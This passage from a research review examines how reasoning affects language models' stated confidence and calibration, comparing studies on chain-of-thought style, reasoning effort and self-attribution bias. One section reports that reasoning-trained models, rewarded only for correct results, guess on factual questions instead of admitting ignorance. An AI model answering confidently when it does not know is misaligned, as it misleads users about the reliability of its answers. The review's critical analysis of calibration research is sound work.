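Some of the improvement in the reasoning models might just be recovery from an unfamiliar situation. Their developers trained them to reason at length before answering, and a prompt that cuts off their reasoning at 0% prevents that. Without any reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.150 and an AUROC of 0.689 on TriviaQA, both worse than the ordinary Qwen2.5-Instruct's scores with its usual short reasoning. But unfamiliarity doesn't easily explain why the improvement continued through the later tenths of the reasoning.

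*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) also reports that a DeepSeek model's stated confidence improved greatly when it had to write a long chain of thought before answering, even on simple factual questions.

### Exploratory and one-sided reasoning

Long reasoning differs from short reasoning in several ways. It covers rival answers, contains more phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", and in this experiment ended with a passage about confidence. To find out which of these differences mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought, gave the edited text back to the model as its own reasoning, and collected a new answer and confidence.

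One question is which country has the Order of the Elephant as its highest order. In the original reasoning, the model suggests Denmark, considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and returns to Denmark, adding that it might be mixing the order up with another. One edited version removes the doubts but keeps the other countries. Another keeps only the supporting steps: orders are honours that countries give, this one is associated with Denmark, and people mention it in connection with the Danish royal family. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, produced both edited versions. The experimenters checked 100 examples of each type and found that 91 of the first and all 100 of the second met their criteria.

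| Text before the answer | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No passage about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Only steps that support the answer | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
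| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

With only the supporting steps left, the gain in ECE disappeared: ECE was about as bad as with no reasoning, and slightly worse on TriviaQA. Discrimination suffered less. The supporting steps alone kept about half of the AUROC gain on TriviaQA and more than four fifths of it on NonambigQA.

Average confidence shows the same thing. If the model was overconfident at every level on NonambigQA, it averaged about 82% with no reasoning, 84% with the one-sided version and 69% with the full reasoning. A supporting reason likewise left the confidence of Koriat and colleagues' participants almost unchanged. But their confidence did follow the strength of that reason, which suggests why one-sided reasoning might still help a model tell right answers from wrong ones. When a model knows a fact, it may likewise produce more specific support for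 it, and that could raise its confidence in right answers more than in wrong ones. (The parallel has limits. People who wrote a reason for each option before choosing did not become better calibrated, although what they did looks a lot like exploratory reasoning.)

The passage about confidence made little difference. Removing it raised ECE slightly on TriviaQA and lowered it slightly on NonambigQA, while AUROC fell by 0.019 and 0.031, respectively. Prompting a model to reason carefully about its confidence may therefore help less than prompting it to consider other answers.

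Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident but raised its AUROC to 0.837 on TriviaQA, the best figure in the table. The model reported almost nothing but 95% and 65%, and it was generally right at 95% and wrong at 65%. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the use of only two values, but that can't be the whole explanation. AUROC counts ties as half, so merging several values into one raises it only if, among those values, wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. The edited reasoning did separate right answers from wrong ones better, and the hedges seem to have lowered average confidence while making the ranking less accurate.

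Because the model and the questions stayed the same, these edits show that the text of the reasoning affects the stated confidence. They don't fully separate the effect of exploring rival answers from the effect of length, since deleting those answers also makes the text much shorter. But length alone is a poor explanation, because calibration did not reliably improve when the experimenters forced the models to continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning.

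### Showing ordinary models how to explore

If the style of reasoning matters, an ordinary model should benefit from adopting it. Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning into the prompts of three ordinary models. The examples came from TriviaQA questions that were not in the test.

All three models improved in ECE, Brier score and AUROC on both factual sets. GLM-4 gained the most. On TriviaQA, its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. On NonambigQA, its ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126 and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715. Accuracy rose by less than three percentage points, so higher accuracy can account for only a small part of these gains.

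However, the starting figures were somewhat low. They come from a two-turn test, in which the model reasons about the question first and then reports its confidence, and the ordinary models often did worse on it than on the single-turn test. With the examples, Qwen2.5-Instruct's AUROC on NonambigQA rose from 0.658 to 0.696, still below the 0.720 it reached in the single-turn test without them. GLM-4 and EXAONE-3.5 did beat their single-turn results with the examples, on both ECE and AUROC.

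This is some of the best evidence that reasoning style matters in its own right, because nobody retrained the models. It also means a developer could get part of the benefit just by changing the prompt. The examples were trivia questions, as were many of the test questions, so it is less clear how well three examples would work for a legal question, for instance.

### Token probability after reasoning

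Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, got much less encouraging results. They gave seven ordinary models more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They used one prompt that asked only for the letter of the answer and another that asked the model to think in at least three steps first. Both prompts contained the same sample question about a car's average speed. In the reasoning version, the sample answer worked through the calculation without considering any alternative.

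Confidence here is the probability that the model assigned to the answer letter it chose. All seven models became more accurate and more confident when they reasoned before answering. Their confidence rose more when they were wrong than when they were right.

Fu and colleagues then looked separately at the questions on which a model chose the same letter under both prompts. Accuracy on these questions is the same under both, so any change in ECE must come from the model's confidence. The table gives ECE for the direct answer, then for the answer after reasoning.

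| Model | All questions | Same letter both times |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

The last column shows that reasoning made the two OpenAI models' token probabilities slightly less accurate too. Reasoning appears to help these models when all questions are included because it led them to get more questions right. The harm ranged from 0.02 for GPT-4o to 0.15 for the two Llama models.

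After reasoning, the probability of a letter depends heavily on the text before it, as in the "which leaves 12" example. It can rise even when that text doesn't support the letter. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a model had to pick which of four signs is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning listed all four as symptoms, but it then chose a slow heartbeat, which was the right answer. Its confidence in that choice was about ten percentage points higher than when it had answered directly.

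The probability a model gives its answer after reasoning still carries some information about whether the answer is correct. In another example, the model reasoned coherently to a wrong answer and gave it a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% after sound reasoning. A user who took the 94% literally would be misled, but one who compared it with the probabilities of the model's other answers might notice that it was low.

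The larger rise in confidence for wrong answers may not reflect a loss of discrimination, because confidence was already higher for right answers and had less room to rise. If confidence in a right answer goes from 90% to 99% and in a wrong one from 60% to 94%, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 5, but AUROC does not change because it depends only on which answer ranks higher. The ECE results do show that these models' token probabilities became a worse guide to how often the models were right.

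Results were worst in subjects that call for little reasoning, such as history and moral disputes. Reasoning before answering had a negligible effect on accuracy in these subjects and in many cases lowered it, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably.

### Fewer admissions of ignorance

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted how often models did so on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and FreshQA. They also measured the models' stated confidence on these questions and on several reasoning tests. They compared ordinary models with two kinds of reasoning model. The first kind, which includes R1-Distill-Qwen, had been trained to imitate long reasoning written by a stronger model. The second kind had also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. All the models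 had to reason before answering.

On the reasoning tests, the reasoning models looked far better calibrated. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, ECE fell from 0.752 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.240 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. But accuracy also rose, from 9.67% to 65.7%. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence rose from about 85% to 90%, so higher accuracy explains the entire improvement in ECE. The rise in AUROC from 0.695 to 0.813 is better evidence of self-knowledge. Skywork-32B, which builds on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with reinforcement learning, was less accurate on these problems (51.3%) but had a lower ECE (0.183) and a higher AUROC (0.928).

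Zeng and colleagues also report that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, scored lower than Qwen2.5-32B on AUPRC-N, which measures how well low confidence picks out wrong answers. On the AIME problems, the scores were 0.753 and 0.959 respectively. Guessing would score the share of answers that are wrong, which was about 0.34 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.90 for Qwen2.5-32B. The reasoning model beat guessing by a much wider margin, so its lower score does not show that its errors had become harder to separate from right answers, which is how Zeng and colleagues interpret such drops.

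Factual questions gave a different picture. The table shows how many questions in SimpleQA and FreshQA together each model did not attempt.

| Size or family | Ordinary model | Trained on another model's reasoning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 480 | – | 81 |

The smaller reasoning models answered over a thousand questions that their ordinary counterparts had not answered, and their accuracy barely changed. At 32 billion parameters, accuracy on SimpleQA was 5.32% for the ordinary model, 7.28% for R1-Distill-Qwen and 6.80% for Skywork. Users of the reasoning models would usually have received a wrong answer, where the ordinary model would often have told them it had none.

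The reasoning models declined fewer questions, and their stated confidence did not make up for this. On SimpleQA, ECE rose from 0.623 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.702 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and AUROC stayed at about 0.61. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on attempted questions, so part of the difference may come from the reasoning models attempting harder questions that the ordinary models declined. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 also declined fewer questions than DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate on SimpleQA (29.7% against 21.4%) and had a lower ECE (0.324 against 0.515). Reasoning may therefore worsen calibration on factual questions mainly in smaller models.

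The training, rather than the reasoning itself, could be responsible for the missing refusals. If a developer rewards only correct results, guessing earns more reward than declining, because a guess is sometimes right. Every model in this comparison reasoned before answering, including the ordinary ones that declined so often. The results therefore show that turning a model into a reasoning model makes it less likely to decline questions it can't answer, but not that writing a chain of thought has this effect on a given model.

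### Why the experiments disagree

Fu and colleagues differ from Yoon and colleagues mainly in using models that reasoned in the ordinary way instead of exploring alternatives, and in measuring token probability instead of stated confidence. The cut-off test helps to separate these two differences because it includes ordinary models reporting stated confidence. Those models did not improve with reasoning either, and on NonambigQA they got worse. Using stated confidence is therefore not enough to produce the benefit, and the style of reasoning must account for a good part of the disagreement.

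It is harder to tell how much the choice of confidence measure contributes, because the comparison lacks token probabilities taken after exploratory reasoning. Exploratory reasoning also ends by settling on an answer, which may make that answer as predictable as it was in Fu and colleagues' experiment. If so, the same chain of thought could improve a model's stated confidence while making its token probability useless as an estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. A developer who wants a token probability for a multiple-choice answer would do better to measure it before the model reasons, at least for models like the two Llamas.

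Zeng and colleagues disagree with Yoon and colleagues about factual questions, even though both groups tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The questions differed a lot in difficulty. Both models got about half of NonambigQA right but less than a tenth of SimpleQA, where even a large drop in confidence would leave a model overconfident. How the models were asked for their confidence probably matters too. Yoon and colleagues had them choose from labelled ranges and, where necessary, made them write a passage about their confidence. When they asked for only a probability on the same NonambigQA questions, R1-Distill-Qwen's advantage in ECE vanished.

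The type of task also affects discrimination. In Zeng and colleagues' results at 32 billion parameters, the model trained with reinforcement learning had a higher AUROC than the ordinary model on competition problems (0.928 compared with 0.695), but the same AUROC on SimpleQA (0.615). That fits the expectation that reasoning helps a model notice faulty steps more than missing facts. A model can check its answer to a competition problem by substituting it back into an equation, whereas it has no such check for an obscure date. But AUROC also rose on some factual sets, including FreshQA (from 0.732 to 0.789) and both of those that Yoon and colleagues used.

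## Longer reasoning compared with shorter

When Yoon and colleagues cut reasoning models' chains of thought short, the models' stated confidence became less accurate, but making them reason past their usual stopping point did not reliably improve it. Many developers now let users choose how much a model reasons, either by setting effort to low, medium or high or by capping the number of tokens. More reasoning often produces more correct answers. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that it also makes models overconfident, but their evidence is narrower than their abstracts imply.

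### How question difficulty can mislead

A model tends to write more about questions that are hard for it. The easiest way to study the effect of length, comparing the calibration of answers with long reasoning to that of answers with short reasoning, would therefore be misleading.

Longer reasoning can be correlated with overconfidence simply because harder questions get longer answers. For example, a model might state 90% confidence in every answer, write 500 tokens on each of 100 easy questions and get 90 right, and write 3,000 tokens on each of 100 hard questions and get 50 right. Its short answers would be perfectly calibrated and its long ones overconfident by 40 percentage points. But if its scores and stated confidence would be the same with the lengths swapped, difficulty accounts for the whole correlation.

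Question difficulty can even hide a benefit of longer reasoning. If only 40 of the hard answers would have been right after 500 tokens, the longer reasoning reduced overconfidence on those questions from 50 points to 40, even though comparing the sorted answers makes it look harmful.

An experimenter can rule out this explanation by varying the amount of reasoning on the same questions, or by cutting off one chain of thought at successive points, as Yoon and colleagues did. Comparing long and short answers sampled for the same question is a weaker test. It removes differences between questions, but an attempt that starts badly may also run longer.

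Each experiment below that varies the amount of reasoning uses a fixed set of questions. Comparing the settings is valid only if the model gives a usable answer to the same questions at every setting, and in some of these experiments it did not.

### Confidence in wrong answers as effort rises

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The questions came from SimpleQA, five MMLU subjects, ARC-Challenge (science), StrategyQA (questions that need unstated intermediate steps) and GPQA (graduate-level science). All four models got more than 90% right on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, but less than 40% on SimpleQA. They typically stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong.

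The effort experiment used only Claude and o3-mini, because the other two models did not give enough control over the amount of reasoning. The experimenters ran o3-mini at OpenAI's low, medium and high settings. They estimated how many tokens each setting used and gave Claude matching budgets.

The results, averaged over the two models, depended on the questions:

- **GPQA.** From low to high effort, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, average confidence rose by about 5 points, half as much as accuracy.
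- **StrategyQA.** Accuracy and calibration barely changed.
- **SimpleQA.** Accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more, so confidence increased without enough new right answers to justify it.

According to the abstract, reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". However, average calibration across all the question sets improved because the extra reasoning led to more correct answers.

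The best evidence of harm comes from the questions that a model got wrong at all three effort levels. Mei and colleagues found that ECE on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude between low and high effort. Because accuracy on these questions is zero, ECE equals the average stated confidence.

The two figures therefore directly measure how much more confident each model became in its wrong answers. The questions are the same at every level, so difficulty cannot explain the rise. Mei and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Shynkaruk and Thompson that found a similar effect in people. Participants with more time to think reported higher confidence even when they kept the same answer.

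This method covers only errors that remain after longer reasoning, because it excludes questions that the extra reasoning corrected. It also doesn't show whether discrimination changed, because confidence in correct answers may have risen too. For Claude, a 2-point rise in confidence would make little difference to a reader.

### Asking for a range instead of a percentage

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, measured confidence differently, by asking models to estimate population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. For each of 400 questions, a model gave its best estimate and a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability. Bayesian elicitation means getting such probability judgements from an expert or a model. They tested nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude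 Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, most at three levels of effort.

A calibrated model's ranges would contain the truth 95% of the time. These models' ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reasoning effort. When all the reasoning models were pooled, more effort did not significantly change that share. It did make the ranges significantly wider relative to the estimates, whereas growing overconfidence would have narrowed them. Both results can be true because a range far from the truth can widen a little and still miss it.

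The error figures show how changing the set of answered questions affects the results. The table gives the share of questions with a usable answer, then the median error as a percentage of the true value.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.2% answered, 5.9% error | 85.5%, 25.7% | 100%, 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.5%, 15.9% | – | 100%, 20.9% |
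| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2%, 23.6% | 98.5%, 22.9% | 98.2%, 22.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.2%, 70.6% | 88.0%, 39.0% | 86.8%, 37.3% |

At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner usually spent its whole budget of 2,000 tokens on reasoning and returned nothing. Its error was four times as large with more reasoning, but Hobor and colleagues attribute the low error at low effort to the few questions it did answer, which tended to be easier. Gemini 3 Pro showed a milder form of the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 answered nearly everything at every level, and its error hardly changed. GPT-5.2 improved a lot from low to medium effort while answering slightly more questions, so the extra reasoning probably helped it.

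The same problem affects the pooled result. If some models answered mainly easy questions at low effort, low effort will look better than it was, and the comparison could hide a modest benefit from longer reasoning.

Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence without making the models reason longer. They used 30% of the answers to find the factor by which a model's ranges had to be widened to contain the truth 95% of the time, then widened the remaining ranges by that factor. This method, called conformal prediction, brought coverage close to 95% for most groups of answers. But it applies the same factor to every answer a model gave on a dataset at a given reasoning effort, so it doesn't identify the worst estimates.

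### Predicting how sure the experts are

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) make the strongest claim against long reasoning in their title, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. Their main test used sentences from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, in which scientists label many findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the label and asked a model to supply it. A second test used the International Agency for Research on Cancer's classification of substances and exposures, which ranges from carcinogenic to probably not carcinogenic.

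One study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning budgets from zero to 24,576 tokens. On 300 climate statements, accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way, so the early gain could easily be luck. On cancer classifications, adding reasoning lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%.

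The model's labels also rose further above the experts' with longer reasoning. Lacombe and colleagues scored the labels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and compared the model's average with the experts'. On the climate statements, the model's average was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens of reasoning. On the cancer classifications, the excess rose from 15.6% without reasoning to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

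In this task, "medium confidence" can be the correct answer to a question about a report, so giving that answer differs from rating one's own answer. A model could answer "high" while giving itself only a 40% chance of being correct, and it would be well calibrated if 40% of such answers were correct. Lacombe and colleagues did not ask the model for that probability. They found that some additional reasoning biased its answers towards higher confidence levels, which is a kind of inaccuracy, but they did not measure calibration as this literature usually defines it.

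The results may still reflect how the model reasons. When asked whether a climate finding is well supported, a model may mostly list the evidence for it. Longer reasoning would then include more supporting evidence and lead to a higher label, much as one-sided reasoning left R1-Distill-Qwen overconfident about its own answers.

Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web raised accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than length of reasoning. But the original reports print the label in brackets after each statement, so some searches may have found the answer.

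### A claimed turning point

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that reasoning improves calibration up to some budget $B^*$ and worsens it beyond that point, so a graph of ECE against the budget would be U-shaped.

They derive this by assuming "hypothesis lock-in", in which the first words of a chain of thought commit the language model to an answer. Each later token is more likely to agree with that answer than to contradict it, and stated confidence rises as the agreeing text accumulates. Whether the answer is right depends only on the first step. Under these assumptions, if the answer is wrong, more reasoning can only increase confidence in it.

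They tested the idea on 47 questions that each tend to prompt a particular wrong answer. In one question, a frog climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall each day and slides back 2 metres each night. The frog reaches the top on the eighth day, but the tempting answer is ten days. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answered the questions under four prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning. The table also includes the average confidence implied by the other figures.

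| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The reported ECE rises and then falls, so it is not U-shaped, as Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge. It is also lowest with the heaviest reasoning, where the theory predicts harm.

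The ECE figures cannot be right in any case. Averaging the size of the gap in each bin can never give less than the size of the overall gap, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall figure but not in ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\ge\; \bigl|\text{overall accuracy} - \text{average confidence}\bigr|$$

Without reasoning, ECE must therefore be at least 0.493, not 0.044. The gap between confidence and accuracy was largest without reasoning and smallest with the heaviest reasoning. Confidence started near its maximum and rose by about three points, while accuracy rose by 28 points. The rise in accuracy is also hard to reconcile with lock-in, since a model that never changed its first answer could not have gained so much from reasoning.

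Hiremath and Hiremath call their evidence preliminary and list several limits. They used few questions and one family of models, and they tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning. Only 574 of the 1,368 responses (42%) were usable, and a model that is unsure may be less likely to state a number in the required form. The prompts also changed more than the length of the reasoning, because the heavy one told the model to explore several approaches and check its work. The experiment does not support a turning point, but it is too small to rule one out.

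### One-sided text and confident wording

Lock-in is more plausibly a tendency than a rule. If extra reasoning mostly adds support for one answer, it should raise confidence whether or not that answer is right, as it did on the questions that o3-mini got wrong at every level. Reasoning that also covers other answers should harm calibration less.

In tests by Mei and colleagues, asking for alternative answers improved calibration more than asking for step-by-step reasoning did in three of the four models. The prompt for alternatives asked for the model's five best guesses, with a probability for each, before the final answer. It reduced calibration error for o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini, while accuracy stayed about the same, but Claude became less accurate and less well calibrated. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, or for a confidence at each step, made little difference, presumably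 because these models reason in steps anyway.

The wording of the reasoning might also matter, apart from its content. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases (n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words) that go with high confidence. They collected chains of thought from nine open models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions, added "So, the answer is", and recorded the token probability of the option each model chose. They then fitted one regression to predict this probability from how often each phrase occurs, and another to predict whether the answer was right, to look for phrases that go with confidence but not with accuracy.

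Many of these phrases had no detectable link to accuracy. In R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, "looking" and "answer wait let" went with higher confidence, while "perhaps" and "really stuck" went with lower confidence. Some phrases read oddly because the analysis drops common words. The same phrase often had opposite effects in different models, so there is no general list of words to avoid.

Question difficulty is a confounder here too. A model presumably writes that it is "really stuck" on questions it can't solve, and those questions would lower its confidence even if it never used the words. To test for a causal effect, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to answer again while avoiding the five phrases most strongly tied to high confidence. As a check, they also told the models to use those phrases. Each cell lists the results for ordinary reasoning, the instruction to avoid the phrases,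 and the instruction to use them, in that order.

| Model | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.334, 0.318, 0.312 | 62.7%, 63.0%, 61.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 0.245, 0.079, 0.267 | 62.0%, 25.1%, 48.8% |
| Qwen3 | 0.198, 0.166, 0.167 | 75.9%, 82.6%, 81.5% |
| Nemotron | 0.415, 0.334, 0.409 | 51.0%, 55.3%, 49.6% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.199, 0.194, 0.209 | 79.5%, 73.4%, 71.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.191, 0.191, 0.197 | 78.3%, 79.5%, 79.1% |
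| Llama 3.3 | 0.121, 0.146, 0.148 | 38.2%, 28.2%, 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329, 0.205, 0.245 | 27.4%, 50.1%, 29.7% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285, 0.128, 0.132 | 66.0%, 65.4%, 24.5% |

Avoiding the phrases lowered ECE in seven of the nine models. But using them also lowered it in five, which should not happen if the phrases cause overconfidence. Avoiding them gave a lower ECE than using them in eight models, though by 0.004 or less in three of those. Some of the improvement must come from the instruction itself, or from changes in accuracy.

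Ozaki and colleagues say that suppressing the phrases improves calibration without reducing performance. R1-Distill-Llama is a clear exception. Its ECE improved more than any other model's, but its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing among four options, and its AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.528. Like Model C, it had a low calibration error and almost no ability to identify its mistakes. The results for Phi-4 mini support the method better. Its accuracy barely changed, its ECE fell by more than half, and its AUROC rose from 0.509 to 0.711.

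Telling a model to avoid a phrase can change its whole line of reasoning, including the answer, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the words themselves. Yoon and colleagues isolated this effect better by editing finished reasoning. Removing the hedging phrases made R1-Distill-Qwen more overconfident, but its errors became easier to pick out.

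## Justifying or criticising an answer already given

The experiments on longer reasoning changed what a model wrote before its answer, but users often ask for more after it, with requests such as "explain your answer" or "are you sure?" How much this later writing can add depends partly on whether the model's confidence is already fixed by then.

### When the model forms its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it, or forms an estimate as it finishes the answer and retrieves that estimate later. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and finally a colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

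A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, which produce lists of numbers called activations. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. At the line break before the request for a rating, the model has therefore processed the answer but not the request. If the activations there already determine the rating, the model must have formed its estimate without being asked.

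Kumaran and colleagues tested this by changing activations. They computed the difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding it at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The same change one token later had no effect. They also copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, and the rating dropped even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Copying between two questions with similar confidence had no such effect.

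In another test, Kumaran and colleagues stopped the final colon from drawing on the question and the answer. This changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. With a shorter prompt, blocking the line break instead changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to retrieve an estimate it has already made. But most ratings did not change when the line break was blocked, so it can't be the only route, and Kumaran and colleagues call it the dominant one.

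The stored estimate also contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, from which the model picks its first word, did not affect the rating. The model seems to evaluate the answer separately from producing it, so it could in principle have information that the answer is wrong even after choosing it.

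A justification written after the answer can't change the estimate stored at the line break, because earlier tokens can't draw on later ones. It can only add text that the model could also use when giving its rating. None of these tests put a justification between the answer and the rating, so they don't show how much weight the model would give it. A test on Magistral Small, a reasoning model, suggests that it might get some weight. The model's long chain of thought also carried information about confidence, so disrupting the line break alone had little visible effect. But the chain of thought came before the answer, so it could still affect the estimate.

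### Where the number gets inflated

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. Two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answered factual questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation with the right answer in its place. In some cases the model was much less confident in the right answer than it had been in its own wrong one. The researchers compared the model's internal computation in the two versions of these cases to find which components caused the difference in confidence.

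A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of it. They acted at the last token before the model wrote its confidence score. Adjusting ten of them reduced expected calibration error on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama.

These reductions don't show that the models became better at recognising their errors. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. Llama's scores after the adjustment were almost the same, at 0.018 and 0.161. A milder adjustment gave Llama a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The answers were the same in both cases, so the stronger adjustment probably removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

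If larger models work in the same way, some of their overconfidence arises when they turn an internal estimate into a number, and even a sound justification would not obviously help with that. But the two studies used different models and methods, so it is only a guess that the components Zhao and colleagues found act on the kind of stored estimate that Kumaran and colleagues found.

### Confidence in an answer labelled as the model's own

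A model normally justifies an answer that appears in the conversation as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured how this affects the model's confidence. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each with one of its four options as the answer. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. The model then rated its confidence that the answer was right, and they repeated this for all four options.

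They measured confidence as the probability of the word "true" when the model judged the answer, as a percentage, and as one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer appeared as the model's own. The middle columns are averages over the six open models, and the last two are for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Measure of confidence | Confidence, open models | ECE, open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
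|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | +15.8 points | +0.098 | +7.6 points | +0.077 |
| Percentage | +18.1 points | +0.179 | +11.2 points | +0.087 |
| Verbal label | +26.8 points | +0.261 | +22.2 points | +0.113 |

The gap varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. It was always in the same direction, opposite to the one expected from sycophancy.

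The models had not chosen most of these answers. The researchers put each option into the model's turn, including options the model would have rejected, and its confidence rose anyway. This makes it unlikely that the model was remembering good grounds for its choice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly trusts whatever it appears to have written, since it would otherwise have written something else. (The wording of the prompts may have contributed a little. The percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.)

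Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. Their main test somewhat favours this method. Only one option in four is right, so average confidence should be 25%. It was far above that in both versions, so anything that lowered confidence overall would have reduced ECE. In ordinary use, a model judges only the answer it chose, and these six models chose correctly between 58% and 83% of the time on MMLU, so the same reduction could make some of them underconfident. But the method also reduced average ECE by 0.063 to 0.181 on three other tests, including on mathematics problems that listed no options.

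A model is also less likely to change its answer when it can see it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. In a second turn, the model received advice from a fictitious second model and could revise its answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or contained no recommendation, and the prompt put the adviser's accuracy at between 50% and 100%. The model could see its first answer in half of the trials, while "xx" replaced it in the rest.

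The model changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Some of the changes when it was hidden were due to chance, because the model had to answer again from scratch and the experimenters sampled its words at random. When the first answer was visible, the model changed it only when the adviser disagreed. The adviser disagreed in a third of the trials, so the model changed its answer in about 39% of those.

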